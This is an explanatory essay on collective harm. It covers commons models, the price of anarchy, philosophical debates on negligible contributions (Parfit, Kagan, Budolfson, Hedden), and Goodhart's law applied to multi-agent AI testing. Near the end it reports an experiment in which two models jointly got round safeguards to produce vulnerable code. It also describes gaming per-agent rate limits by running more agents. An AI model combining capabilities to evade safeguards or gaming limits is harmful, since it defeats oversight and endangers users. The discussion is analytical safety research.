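Patience matters much less when there are very many users. Dasgupta and colleagues study a population in which each person is too small to affect the stock. Each person catches fish until another one isn't worth the effort, and would do so however much she cared about the future, because she can't change it. Whether the stock survives depends on how many people there are. If each stops at a hundredth of a unit, 900 people take 9 units a round, and the stock settles at 66. In this model, that is also the best result they could achieve together, because everyone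 already has as much fish as she wants. With 1,100 people, the total catch is 11 units a round, and the stock is gone in 40 rounds. Better nets could do the same damage as the extra 200 people by making it worthwhile for each person to catch a little more.

The model leaves out a lot, including the fact that fish usually become harder to catch as they become scarce, which gives people a reason to stop. But it shows that an empty fishery is poor evidence that the people who fished it were short-sighted. It also helps in interpreting experiments such as *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents drew down a reserve with this growth curve.

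### Why the marginal effects don't add up to the total

If every car does the same damage, multiplying the damage measured for one car by a hundred gives the right total for a hundred cars. This doesn't work when the damage one car does depends on the others.

Suppose the damage, in units, is the square of the number of users. A hundred users then do 10,000 units of damage. If one of them stops, the remaining 99 do 9,801, so her marginal effect is 199. Each of the hundred users has the same marginal effect, and together these effects sum to 19,900, almost twice the total damage.

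The extra 9,900 comes from double counting. When damage is the square of use, each user does 1 unit of damage alone, and each pair of users adds another 2 units. A hundred users form 4,950 pairs, so the total is 100 + 9,900. If Anna leaves, the damage from all her pairs disappears, including the 2 units from her pair with Ben. The same 2 units disappear if Ben leaves instead. Both marginal effects are correct, but adding them counts those 2 units twice.

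Adding the users one at a time avoids this. The first does 1 unit of damage, the second adds 3, the third adds 5, and so on until the hundredth adds 199. The total is exactly 10,000. But if the users are all doing the same thing and differ only in when they arrived, it would be unfair to blame the hundredth for 199 units and the first for 1. Averaged over every possible order, each user adds 100 units.

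The gap can be far larger. In the queue at a load of 99, each job adds 100 seconds of delay at the margin, so the marginal delays from one second's worth of jobs sum to 9,900 seconds, while the actual total is 99 seconds. Someone who removed one job, measured the time saved and multiplied it by the number of jobs would overstate the total delay a hundredfold.

When damage grows more slowly than use, adding up the users' marginal effects instead understates the total. If damage is the square root of use, a hundred users do 10 units of damage, but their marginal effects sum to only about 5. The worn lawn is an extreme case, since each walker's marginal effect is close to zero once the grass has gone. Where harm appears only past a threshold, the marginal effect may be exactly zero for almost everyone.

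Which figure to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to send one more job needs the marginal effect, because that is what her decision changes, while someone deciding whether to build a second computer needs the total.

### How large can the loss be?

Computer scientists measure the loss from selfish behaviour by dividing the total cost in the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost possible. They call this ratio the *price of anarchy*. A ratio of 1 means selfish users do as well as a perfect planner could.

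Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, give an example that goes back to Pigou. Suppose 100 drivers have to cross a town. A long road always takes 60 minutes. A short road takes 0.6 minutes for each car on it, so it takes 60 minutes only if all 100 use it. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour in traffic. If half took the long road, they would still spend an hour, but the other half would cross in 30 minutes. The average would fall from 60 minutes to 45, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

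Roughgarden and Tardos showed that no road network does worse than this small example if the delay on every road is a constant plus a fixed amount for each car. Selfish drivers on such a network spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible plan, however many roads there are and however they connect.

The bound depends on delays rising in a straight line with traffic. Suppose instead that the short road's delay is 60 minutes multiplied by the tenth power of the fraction of drivers on it, so it stays fast until it is nearly full. Everyone still takes it and spends an hour. But if 21 of them took the long road, the other 79 would each spend less than 6 minutes, and the average would be about 17 minutes. The ratio is now 3.5, and it has no upper limit as the curve gets steeper.

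The theorem also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If individual drivers make up a significant share of it, the limit with straight-line delays rises to 5/2, according to *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020).

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of drivers, which matters more for most commons. Drivers choose a road but not whether to travel, and the theorem compares only their travel times. In Gordon's fishery the return also falls in a straight line, yet a hundred owners lose 96% of the possible surplus. The two results differ largely because they count different things. Suppose crossing the town is worth exactly 60 minutes of driving to each person. In equilibrium the trip takes 60 minutes, so they gain nothing from it, whereas the best plan would leave them 15 minutes better off on average. The same traffic could be described as taking a third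 more time than necessary or as destroying all the benefit of the roads.

The same problem arises when people decide whether to join a queue. *On the price of anarchy in a single server queue* (2016) studies customers who travel different distances to reach a server, and compares the most benefit they could get with the benefit they actually get. The ratio can be unlimited, even in the simple case where customers are spread evenly over the distances.

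The price of anarchy can also be near 1 when roads are badly congested. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) calculates the ratio for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research. Up to about 37,000 trips an hour, selfish drivers do as well as a planner could. With more traffic they do worse, but as the traffic becomes very heavy the ratio falls back towards 1. Presumably this is because a planner can only help by sending cars to emptier roads, and by then there are none. Drivers lose more time than they do in lighter traffic, but hardly any of that loss is due to their choice of route.

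Extra capacity can substitute for planning. Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, shows that if the delay on each link of a network follows the queue formula, doubling every link's capacity reduces delay at least as much as routing all the traffic perfectly. But this result also assumes a fixed amount of traffic. If enough people are willing to wait a second for a job, doubling the computer's capacity to 200 jobs a second raises the load to 199, and every job again takes a second.

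## Does an agent do harm if its own contribution changes almost nothing?

The herder Clara kept her cow because selling it would leave the field looking much the same, but keeping it cost her nine neighbours a total of £135 a year. If the same loss were spread across a million neighbours, each would lose about a hundredth of a penny, too little to find in their accounts. Philosophers disagree about whether she would then be harming anyone.

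In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village at lunchtime, when a hundred villagers each have a plate of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would miss a single bean, but together the thefts leave the villagers hungry. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), explain that for Glover, each bandit's share of the harm equals the loss of one villager's lunch, even though it is spread across all the villagers. Glover called this the Principle of Divisibility.

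### Parfit's torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, built on Glover's work with a harsher case. In what he calls the bad old days, each of a thousand torturers turns the switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but a thousand turns leave him in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer the same pain as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

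Parfit thought it absurd that the new routine could make the torturers innocent. He concluded that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people even if they are trivial or too small to notice. His everyday example is a commuter who takes the car instead of the bus and so delays a hundred people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. Either way, other people lose more than half an hour in total. Most people would dismiss a two-second delay, and if they all do, they all sit in traffic. Parfit suggested that ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does a lot of harm gives somebody a serious complaint, whereas the same harm spread over a million strangers may give nobody one.

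Parfit believed that each torturer acts wrongly because a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer adds about a thousandth of a torture to each of a thousand victims, which comes to as much as he did in the bad old days. Parfit argued for this belief by supposing the opposite, that a pain cannot get worse unless the sufferer can notice the change. Then the pain after one turn is no worse than before, the pain after two turns is no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand, so the victim in agony would be no worse off than he was at the start. To avoid this conclusion, one has to accept either that pains can worsen unnoticed or that a series of steps can make a pain worse even though no single step does.

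Parfit did not want to rest his case on this because of another example, in which only one torturer turns up for work one morning. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as five hundred turns would produce. The torturer presses his button, with the same effect as the 501st turn on an ordinary day. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong but knew that many people disagreed. Those people could still condemn the thousand torturers for what they do together. He therefore proposed that an agent should ask whether its act belongs to a set of acts that together harm other people. In his view, an agent that knows its act belongs to such a set, and believes that enough others will act, acts wrongly even if its own act harms nobody.

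The proposal needs a rule for deciding who belongs to the set. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, given what the other did. Parfit defined the guilty group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen but no one uninvolved in the shooting.

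The rule is hard to apply when more people act than are needed to cause the harm. Suppose five hundred walkers a day are enough to kill the grass on a lawn, and a thousand cross it. Any 501 of them could have saved the grass by going round, so there are very many smallest groups, and each walker belongs to some and not to others. Parfit discusses this problem in a rescue where the weight of four people is enough to raise a lift and five climb on. His answer depends on what the rescuers believe, because nobody has a reason to join a group that he thinks is already large enough. That is sensible for rescuers, but if it applied to harm as well, it would excuse any walker who believed the grass would die anyway, and either of two gunmen who knew about the other.

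Parfit later gave up the appeal to sets. In a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that one never needs to consider the effects of what people do together.

### Kagan's chickens

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also tried to avoid appealing to sets of acts. He wrote on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and he found it unclear what a member of a group should do when the group's duty conflicts with her own. But if only the results of her own act count, and her act makes no difference, a consequentialist seems to have no grounds for objecting to it.

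Kagan answered that a shopper who thinks her purchase makes no difference may be wrong. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. One purchase in 25 sets off an order, and the farm raises and kills another 25 birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths. The expected number of deaths, meaning the average over many such purchases, is 1/25 × 25, or one. The size of the crate doesn't change this average, because an order of 500 would kill twenty times as many birds but be a twentieth as likely to depend on her purchase.

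Kagan then corrected a detail. Whether a shopper makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If 75 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders three crates. If any one of them had stayed at home, he would have sold 74 and ordered two. Each of the 75 therefore makes a difference of 25 chickens, so the marginal effects again sum to far more than the total. If 67 people buy, he orders two crates with or without any one of them, so nobody makes a difference. As long as the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between one crate and the next, the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

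The argument therefore assumes that the butcher's orders keep pace with his sales and that the shopper has no idea how close the day's total will be to the next crate. If a reliable informant instead tells her that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, her purchase will not hurt any chicken, and Kagan accepted that a consequentialist could not then object to it on the chickens' behalf.

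Parfit had used the same reasoning about elections. He cited an estimate that a voter in a large, closely fought American state had about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding who became president. The country then had about two hundred million people. If the better candidate's victory were worth $10 to the average American, it would be worth $2 billion in total, and a one in a hundred million chance of bringing it about would be worth $20. A voter who cares equally about everyone should therefore vote if she values the time and trouble at less than $20, while a selfish voter should stay at home, because the same chance of gaining her own $10 is worth almost nothing.

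Parfit also considered an engineer who ignores all risks of one in a million. If each of a nuclear reactor's ten thousand parts has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the reactor will have a catastrophe every hundred days on average.

### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepted that thresholds exist but argued that a shopper's chance of hitting one is lower than Kagan's argument needs. His example is Richard, who sells paper T-shirts from his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

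One buyer could in principle cause Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people bought shirts that month. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so that they fall between 14,000 and 16,000 about 95% of the time. The chance of exactly 18,000 is then about one in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by the 5,000 extra shirts gives an expected effect of one extra shirt for every 16 million purchases. Yet Richard prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells, so the average effect is a very bad guide to the effect of one more buyer.

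Budolfson argued that real supply chains have slack of this sort at every stage. Wholesalers sell old meat to dog food plants, and ranchers get through a bad year by feeding their cattle less. He added that a purchase may achieve little even if its effect reaches the rancher. If it raised the price of cattle by a cent, a rancher who already keeps as many animals as his land and budget allow would hardly change the size of his herd. So the effect may be too small to make up for how unlikely it is.

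Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replied that slack moves the thresholds further apart without removing them. If the butcher reacts only to every hundredth sale, a shopper's chance of triggering an order falls to 1 in 100, but the order grows to about a hundred birds. Ranchers' decisions also change over time. Lower profits deter newcomers and lead some ranchers to switch to sheep, so an effect that is missing this year may appear in five years.

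Hedden also pointed out that the T-shirt buyer in Budolfson's example knows the exact threshold and Richard's sales history. An ordinary shopper buying chicken knows neither of these things, and Hedden doubted that even industry experts could say where the thresholds lie.

A tie that lets one more vote decide an election can be far more likely when the voter is unsure how others will vote. In an election with 10,000 other voters, if each has a 55% chance of voting for the favourite, independently of the others, the chance of a tie is about one in a trillion trillion. If the voter knows only that this percentage is between 45 and 65, with every value equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Budolfson's point holds for someone with a precise and trustworthy forecast. Hedden accepts it for lopsided elections, where voters know from polls roughly how far they are from the threshold.

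Budolfson could reply, as Hedden discusses in a footnote, that a shopper who knows neither the sales nor the thresholds might still know that firms like Richard's deliberately keep sales away from the thresholds. Hedden doubts that this happens in a market with many independent producers. Even in Richard's case, the gap would have to change if demand did. If his sales drifted up to 30,000 a month and he kept the same proportion of spare stock, he would print 40,000. The spare stock would delay his response to demand but also make it larger, since he would eventually print four extra shirts for every three extra sales.

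Budolfson also argued that when one household turns off its lights, the expected effect on power production is essentially zero, because the change is lost in tiny voltage shifts and rounded meter readings. This is less convincing than his T-shirt example. A grid stores very little energy, so its generators have to keep matching what people use, including changes too small for a meter to show.

Kagan's conclusion can also hold if a purchase causes far less than one death on average. Hedden notes that if a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure a hundred people get from eating a chicken each, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough to make the purchase wrong. Norcross, who also defends the argument, maintains that quite different estimates would still count against buying meat. Budolfson therefore has to show that the expected effect is close to zero, not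 just well below one. He does not seem to have shown this for chickens, and he has shown it for T-shirts only because he wrote the example so that the buyer knows where sales stand relative to the threshold.

### When no single step seems to hurt

All of this assumes that there are thresholds. The torture machine doesn't seem to have any, since no single turn of a switch makes a difference a victim can feel. Nefsky calls the general difficulty the problem of collective harm. Many acts together do serious damage, even though no single act seems to make things worse.

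Kagan argued that cases like the torture machine, as Parfit described it, are impossible. If one victim is connected to a machine with a thousand switches and asked at each setting whether he is in pain, he says no with every switch off and yes with every switch on. His answer must therefore change between some pair of neighbouring settings. The change could be slight. He might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Kagan took this to show that the two settings feel different. On this view, the machine works like the butcher's shop, because some switches matter and each torturer might be flipping one of them. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, adds that expected harm depends little on whether a few acts make a large difference or many acts each make a tiny one.

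The victim's answers may not be a perfect guide to his pain. Hedden suggests, for instance, that tissue damage could change his answers without changing his pain. Kagan could drop the interviews and insist that pain cannot increase over a thousand steps without increasing at one of them. But Nefsky replied in 2011, as Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch*, that Kagan would then be treating an ancient puzzle as if it had an obvious solution. Pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, although pulling out all of them does, and not everyone concludes that there must be one decisive hair.

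Barnett offered an argument that avoids both objections. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to ten thousand drops, which make a pint. Suppose, as Nefsky's side believes, that one drop more or less never affects how much anyone suffers. The traveller at the bottom proposes that everyone else move down a step while she goes to the top. Each of the others loses one drop, so none of them suffers more. She gains almost a pint and suffers much less, so the group as a whole must be better off.

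But there is still one traveller on every step, and the canteens haven't changed. If the travellers all feel thirst in the same way, the total suffering must be the same as before. They could repeat the move ten thousand times, supposedly improving matters each time, and end up where they began. Barnett concluded that a single drop can affect someone's suffering.

This argument assumes that if one person suffers less and nobody suffers more, there is less suffering in total. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson, in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, strengthen Barnett's case but point out that an opponent could reject a premise of this kind. Rejecting it would be hard to defend, because the opponent could no longer say that giving a thirsty person a drink reduces the total amount of suffering when nobody suffers more as a result.

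Hedden reached a similar conclusion from the meaning of "exactly as painful as". If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second is exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So if each step leads to a state exactly as painful as the last, a thousand steps cannot lead from comfort to agony. Hedden suggests that people find it believable that neighbouring settings are *almost* exactly as painful as each other, and these small differences can add up to a large one. The victim's failure to notice a difference doesn't prove that there is none, since an animal that cannot compare its own pains can still be in more pain at one time than at another.

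Even so, Hedden conceded that in some cases no step makes things worse. Suppose each switch makes the pain slightly stronger but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back. A slightly stronger burning pain may be neither better nor worse than the throbbing one before it, nor exactly as bad, because the two are too different to compare that finely. Yet a strong pain of either kind is clearly worse than a faint one. Climate change could be like this, since a small increase in emissions helps some people, hurts others, and may affect who is born.

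Kagan's reasoning doesn't cover this case, but Hedden found that uncertainty about what other people will do can support the same conclusion. Suppose a thousand people each have a switch, and one of them, Dana, thinks the number of others who will flip theirs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. The total number of flipped switches is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999 if she leaves hers alone, and anything from 1 to 1,000 if she flips it. Every total from 1 to 999 has the same chance either way, so flipping her switch only replaces a one in a thousand chance of almost no pain with a one in a thousand chance of the full torture.

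This argument works even if nobody can identify the switch that does the damage. But it depends on Dana having no idea how many others will act, and on a disputed rule for making decisions. Hedden admits that the result can change if she has a better idea of the number. Schoenfield, whom Hedden cites, defends a principle that would let Dana flip her switch, because she can be certain that flipping it will not make the outcome worse, whatever the others do.

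### Nolt's one person

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt published an estimate of the harm that an average American does by emitting greenhouse gases over a lifetime. Kawall (2011) summarises the calculation in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*. Nolt put the average American's share of the total at roughly one two-billionth, and supposed that climate change would cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years. He therefore held the average American responsible for the suffering or death of one person.

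Kawall objected to the moral comparison, arguing that a two-billionth share in harming two billion people is less bad than harming one person. A separate question is whether the figure measures what a person's emissions do.

Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, discusses a general method for such estimates, which divides the person's emissions, *d*, by total emissions, *e*, and multiplies the result by the total harm, *h*. He points out that this is not an expected-harm calculation, because it ignores how likely any effect is. Kagan had rejected this kind of calculation for the related reason that belonging to a group that does harm doesn't imply that one's own act had any bad results.

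Parfit's example of the trapped miners shows that an agent's equal share of a benefit can be far from the difference she makes. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four rescuers are already on their way. If a fifth joins them, her equal share of the credit is 20 lives, but she has saved nobody who would otherwise have died. She would do better to go elsewhere and save 10 people by herself. Suppose instead that only three others are available. Her share would be 25 lives, but all 100 miners will die without her, so she should join even if she could save 50 people somewhere else. Dividing the total equally overstates her effect in the first case and understates it in the second.

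Nolt's division gives the marginal effect if every ton of emissions does the same amount of harm. If harm instead rises with the square of total emissions, the marginal effect is about twice the average, as in the earlier example of a hundred users, and his estimate of one person becomes about two. If harm rises with the square root, the marginal effect is about half the average, and his estimate becomes about half a person.

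The harm one person's emissions do also depends on how the rest of the world responds to climate change. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimated that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world responds very weakly, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. By these estimates, the same person's emissions do more than ten times as much harm in the first case as in the second. The estimates are hard to compare with Nolt's, which also include suffering.

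At the other extreme, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whom Barnett quotes, argued that driving for pleasure on a Sunday harms nobody, because no storm, flood or drought can be traced to it. He is right about the tracing, but a drive could still make a flood very slightly more likely or more severe, and his opponents want to know whether it does.

### When the average will do

If we add agents one at a time, the harms added at each step sum to the total harm, as they did for the hundred users, so the average harm added per step equals the average harm per act. Budolfson quotes a similar argument by Allan Gibbard about people who use more than their share of a strained gas supply. If the total effect is calamitous, at least one of the steps must do harm.

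An agent that is equally likely to be at any of the steps can therefore expect to do the average amount of harm, however unevenly the harm is spread across the steps. That is why Kagan's shopper can expect to cause one death. If every step adds the same amount of harm, as with the hundred drivers, an agent can expect to do the average amount even if it knows exactly how many others are acting.

When harm rises unevenly as contributions add up, the average harm per contribution is a poor guide for an agent that knows roughly how large the total already is. Richard's customer is a long way from the next threshold and can expect to do far less harm than the average. A shopper who knew that the butcher had just sold his 74th chicken of the day, with no more customers to come, could expect to do 25 times the average harm by buying another. On the crowded computer, where delays climb steeply, a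 job does about a hundred times the average harm, and an agent can tell that the queue is long without knowing its exact length.

Markets also complicate the question because other buyers can offset part of one person's effect. If one shopper stops buying chicken, the price may dip slightly, and other people may buy some of what she left. Suppose they buy four more chickens for every ten she gives up. Her effect is then only six fewer chickens. If everyone stopped, the average effect would be the full ten for every ten given up, because nobody would be left to buy more.

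The average predicts the effect of a habit better than the effect of a single act. Someone who buys a chicken every week for fifty years makes 2,600 purchases. If each has an independent 1 in 25 chance of triggering a crate, she will trigger 104 crates, give or take ten or so. She can be almost certain that her habit makes a difference, even though any one purchase probably makes none.

An average can also be a fair way to split a bill even when it is useless for deciding how to act. If a thousand people have worn away a college's lawn and reseeding it costs £10,000, the college can reasonably ask each of them for £10, although none of them could have saved the grass by walking around it.

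## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Sending a job to a nearly idle computer benefits the sender and delays almost nobody, so the users as a whole benefit too. If the computer is crowded, the sender may still benefit, but the users as a whole lose. Goodhart's law describes a similar failure, in which a measure tracks a goal well until people rely on it too heavily. Some AI researchers have used the law to explain how individually harmless agents can do damage together, though economists had a theory of such damage long before.

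### From money targets to wind gauges

The law comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s, many economists hoped to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy, because the two had tended to move together. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, warned at a 1975 conference in Australia that a pattern found in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, an article from the British think tank Radix, notes that he called this a throwaway remark. One reason the pattern might collapse is that banks can invent new kinds of deposit that the official measure of money leaves out.

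In April 1980, for example, the British government published targets for money growth over the next several years. Three months later, money was still growing faster than the target, which suggested that interest rates were too low. The government cut them anyway, and again in November, because it accepted that its policy was already tight enough.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording covers several kinds of failure, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

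In the *regressional* variant, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. The tallest players will probably be good, but not as outstanding as their height suggests.

In the *causal* variant, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who raises her pupils' grades without teaching them anything makes the grades useless as a sign of learning. In the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

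The *extremal* variant of Goodhart's law is the closest match to the crowded computer. In this variant, the measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range, but pushing the measure far enough leads to conditions where that relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One is that people have learned too simple a rule. Suppose an engineer has seen the computer handle only between 10 and 50 jobs a second. Over that range the average delay rises from 0.011 to 0.02 seconds, and a straight line fits it fairly well. At 99 jobs a second, the line predicts an average delay of about 0.03 seconds, but the actual average is one second.

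The other is that the system itself changes beyond some critical level, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *a*. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for and read too low above it. Someone could learn exactly how its readings relate to storm damage in ordinary winds and still be badly wrong in a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones and often come with little or no warning.

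The failure also varies in severity. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. An overused commons resembles the strong form, since each extra user leaves the group worse off.

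### Twenty agents and one threshold

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) extended these ideas to systems with many agents. In what he calls *accidental steering*, several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and together they cause a failure that none of them would have caused alone.

In his first model, the measure equals the goal up to a critical level *a*. Above *a*, the goal equals *a* minus the measure, so raising the measure further lowers the goal. Each agent can raise the measure by less than *a*, but together they can raise it past *a*.

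Suppose *a* is 1, and twenty agents that share the same measure and the same goal each add 0.1.

| Agents acting | Measure | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 2 | −1 |

Any one agent acting alone improves the goal by 0.1, but all twenty together bring the measure to 2 and the goal to 1 − 2 = −1. Someone who tested each agent separately and added up the results would wrongly expect the goal to improve by 2.

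Much of this loss comes from the sudden drop at *a*, where the goal falls from 1 to about 0. If the goal instead fell by 0.1 for each agent after the tenth, it would return to 0 at twenty agents. Manheim's formula includes this sudden drop, which many real resources lack, but the goal would still peak at ten agents without it.

In Manheim's second model, each agent sees only its own variable. The goal rises with the total of these variables up to a threshold *T* and collapses beyond it. If *T* is 10 and each agent adds 1, ten agents bring the goal to 10 and eleven bring it to −11 (leaving out a constant in the formula). Each agent sees a value of 1 in both cases. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in different regions that can see their local fish but not the total catch at which the whole population will collapse.

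Manheim's twenty agents have an easier problem than the hundred drivers, though. The agents share a goal, so any of them that discovered what was happening would do better by stopping, which would raise the goal's value from −1 to −0.9. A driver still gains 8 by driving, even if she knows what her fumes do. The agents are more like Adam, the herder who didn't know that his cow did any harm.

Manheim counts something as a multi-agent failure when an agent's behaviour damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. Read strictly, this definition excludes the drivers, since driving improves each driver's outcome whatever the others do. Manheim also notes that fishing fleets are usually selfish rather than collaborative, and that this makes matters worse. Their selfishness also means that showing them the total catch might not be enough to stop them.

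### Private gain as a measure of the common good

The comparison with Goodhart's law can also apply to selfish agents, if the measure is an agent's own payoff and the goal is everyone's welfare. The computer example shows how well payoff tracks welfare. As before, suppose each result is worth one second of waiting to the person who wants it.

| Load (jobs a second) | Sender's gain from one more job (seconds) | All users' combined gain from that job (seconds) | Total benefit for each second the computer runs (seconds) |
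|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 49 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0 | 81 |
| 95 | 0.8 | −3 | 76 |
| 99 | 0 | −99 | 0 |

Up to a load of about 50, the sender's gain is an excellent measure of the group's gain. At a load of 95, the sender still gains 0.8 seconds, but the users as a whole lose 3 seconds. This is very close to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, except that the change is gradual rather than sudden.

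The example of the hundred drivers fits Goodhart's law less well. The first car makes its driver 8 units better off and the group 91 units worse off, so private gain was never a good guide to the group's gain in that town. It would have been a good guide in a village of five where each car cost every person 1 unit, so a rule of thumb that people learned in the village could mislead them in the town.

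Private gain fails as a measure because it leaves out what happens to other people. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises work on such omissions by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who found that leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic if the system makes the fullest use of the available resources. When resources are limited, getting more of what the goal includes can mean taking resources from what it leaves out.

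An AI agent told only to finish its user's task is in a milder version of this position, since its instructions don't mention the other people waiting for the same server. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that agents built on language models are particularly prone to this. Such an agent may not consider preserving a shared resource at all unless someone explicitly asks it to.

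### One agent's test as a measure of many

The comparison with Goodhart's law is also useful for thinking about testing. A developer may test one agent, find that it does little harm, and take this as evidence that a million copies would be safe. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complained that developers tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact.

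Suppose a rule allows each agent to do at most *e* units of harm. If the harms add up, *n* agents that all obey the rule can do *n* × *e* units in total. For example, if each agent may take up 0.1% of a website's capacity, a thousand agents can take up all of it without breaking the rule. To keep the total from exceeding *H*, the limit for each agent must be at most *H*/*n*. The tester therefore has to know how many agents there will be, which is difficult with software that anyone can copy easily.

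Privacy researchers already calculate how small losses add up. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a system's output can reveal about any one person. In the simplest version of the theory, ten systems that each meet a limit of *e* together guarantee only a limit of 10*e*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that much less is known about how unfairness adds up. If several systems each have to treat somebody slightly worse, they may all pick the same person, but systems designed to work together might cancel out one another's unfairness.

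The total can also far exceed *n* × *e*, as it did for the hundred users whose damage rose with the square of their number. In Manheim's first model, even a limit of zero would not help, because each of the twenty agents does some good when tested alone and would pass.

The harm also depends on when the agents act. If 1,440 agents each visit a website once a day at random times, the site gets about one visit a minute, but if they all share a default time of nine o'clock, it gets all 1,440 visits at once. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem in which shopping agents might all switch to the same seller at once after it cuts its price slightly.

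Other harms come from combining different abilities, so counting agents would not reveal them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards handled different parts of a harmful task. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time when asked, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

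*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that tests of single agents cannot predict how groups of agents behave. This is plausible for the problems it lists, such as collusion and leaked information, but would be too strong for simple overuse of a shared resource. A tester who knows how much processing time one agent needs, how many agents there will be and how delays rise with load can predict the queue quite well. Testers go wrong if they measure only the harm an agent does on an idle machine, which is close to zero, and not how much of the resource it uses.

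For less predictable systems, Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together, starting with a few agents that have few abilities and then adding more of both. The test has to run over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. It also has to be repeated, because the same starting point can lead to different results. This is expensive, so testers use simplified simulations that may differ a lot from real use. When the agents belong to different companies, no company can assemble the whole system, and each has to guess how the others' agents behave.

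Testing one agent on a system that is already as busy as it will be in practice would take fewer resources. This would measure the agent's marginal effect, but not the total harm.

A limit on each agent can also lead to ordinary gaming. If a company may send only a hundred requests a minute from each agent, it can run ten agents and send a thousand. Each agent's score stays the same, but the load on the website is ten times as large.

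### Has anyone mismeasured anything?

A sceptic could object that the herder who buys an extra cow has not mismeasured anything. He wanted to be £85 better off and, if nobody else buys one, he will be. He never used his own profit to judge how the other nine were doing. Pigou's theory of externalities, which came decades before Goodhart's remark, already explains why they lose £135.

This is a good objection where people act on their own behalf, because Goodhart's law applies only when someone uses one thing to judge another. The herder isn't doing that. A landlord is, if he lets the herders decide how many cows to keep because he thinks their profits show what the field can bear. So is a company that judges its AI agent only by user satisfaction, or a regulator who approves a million agents after testing one.

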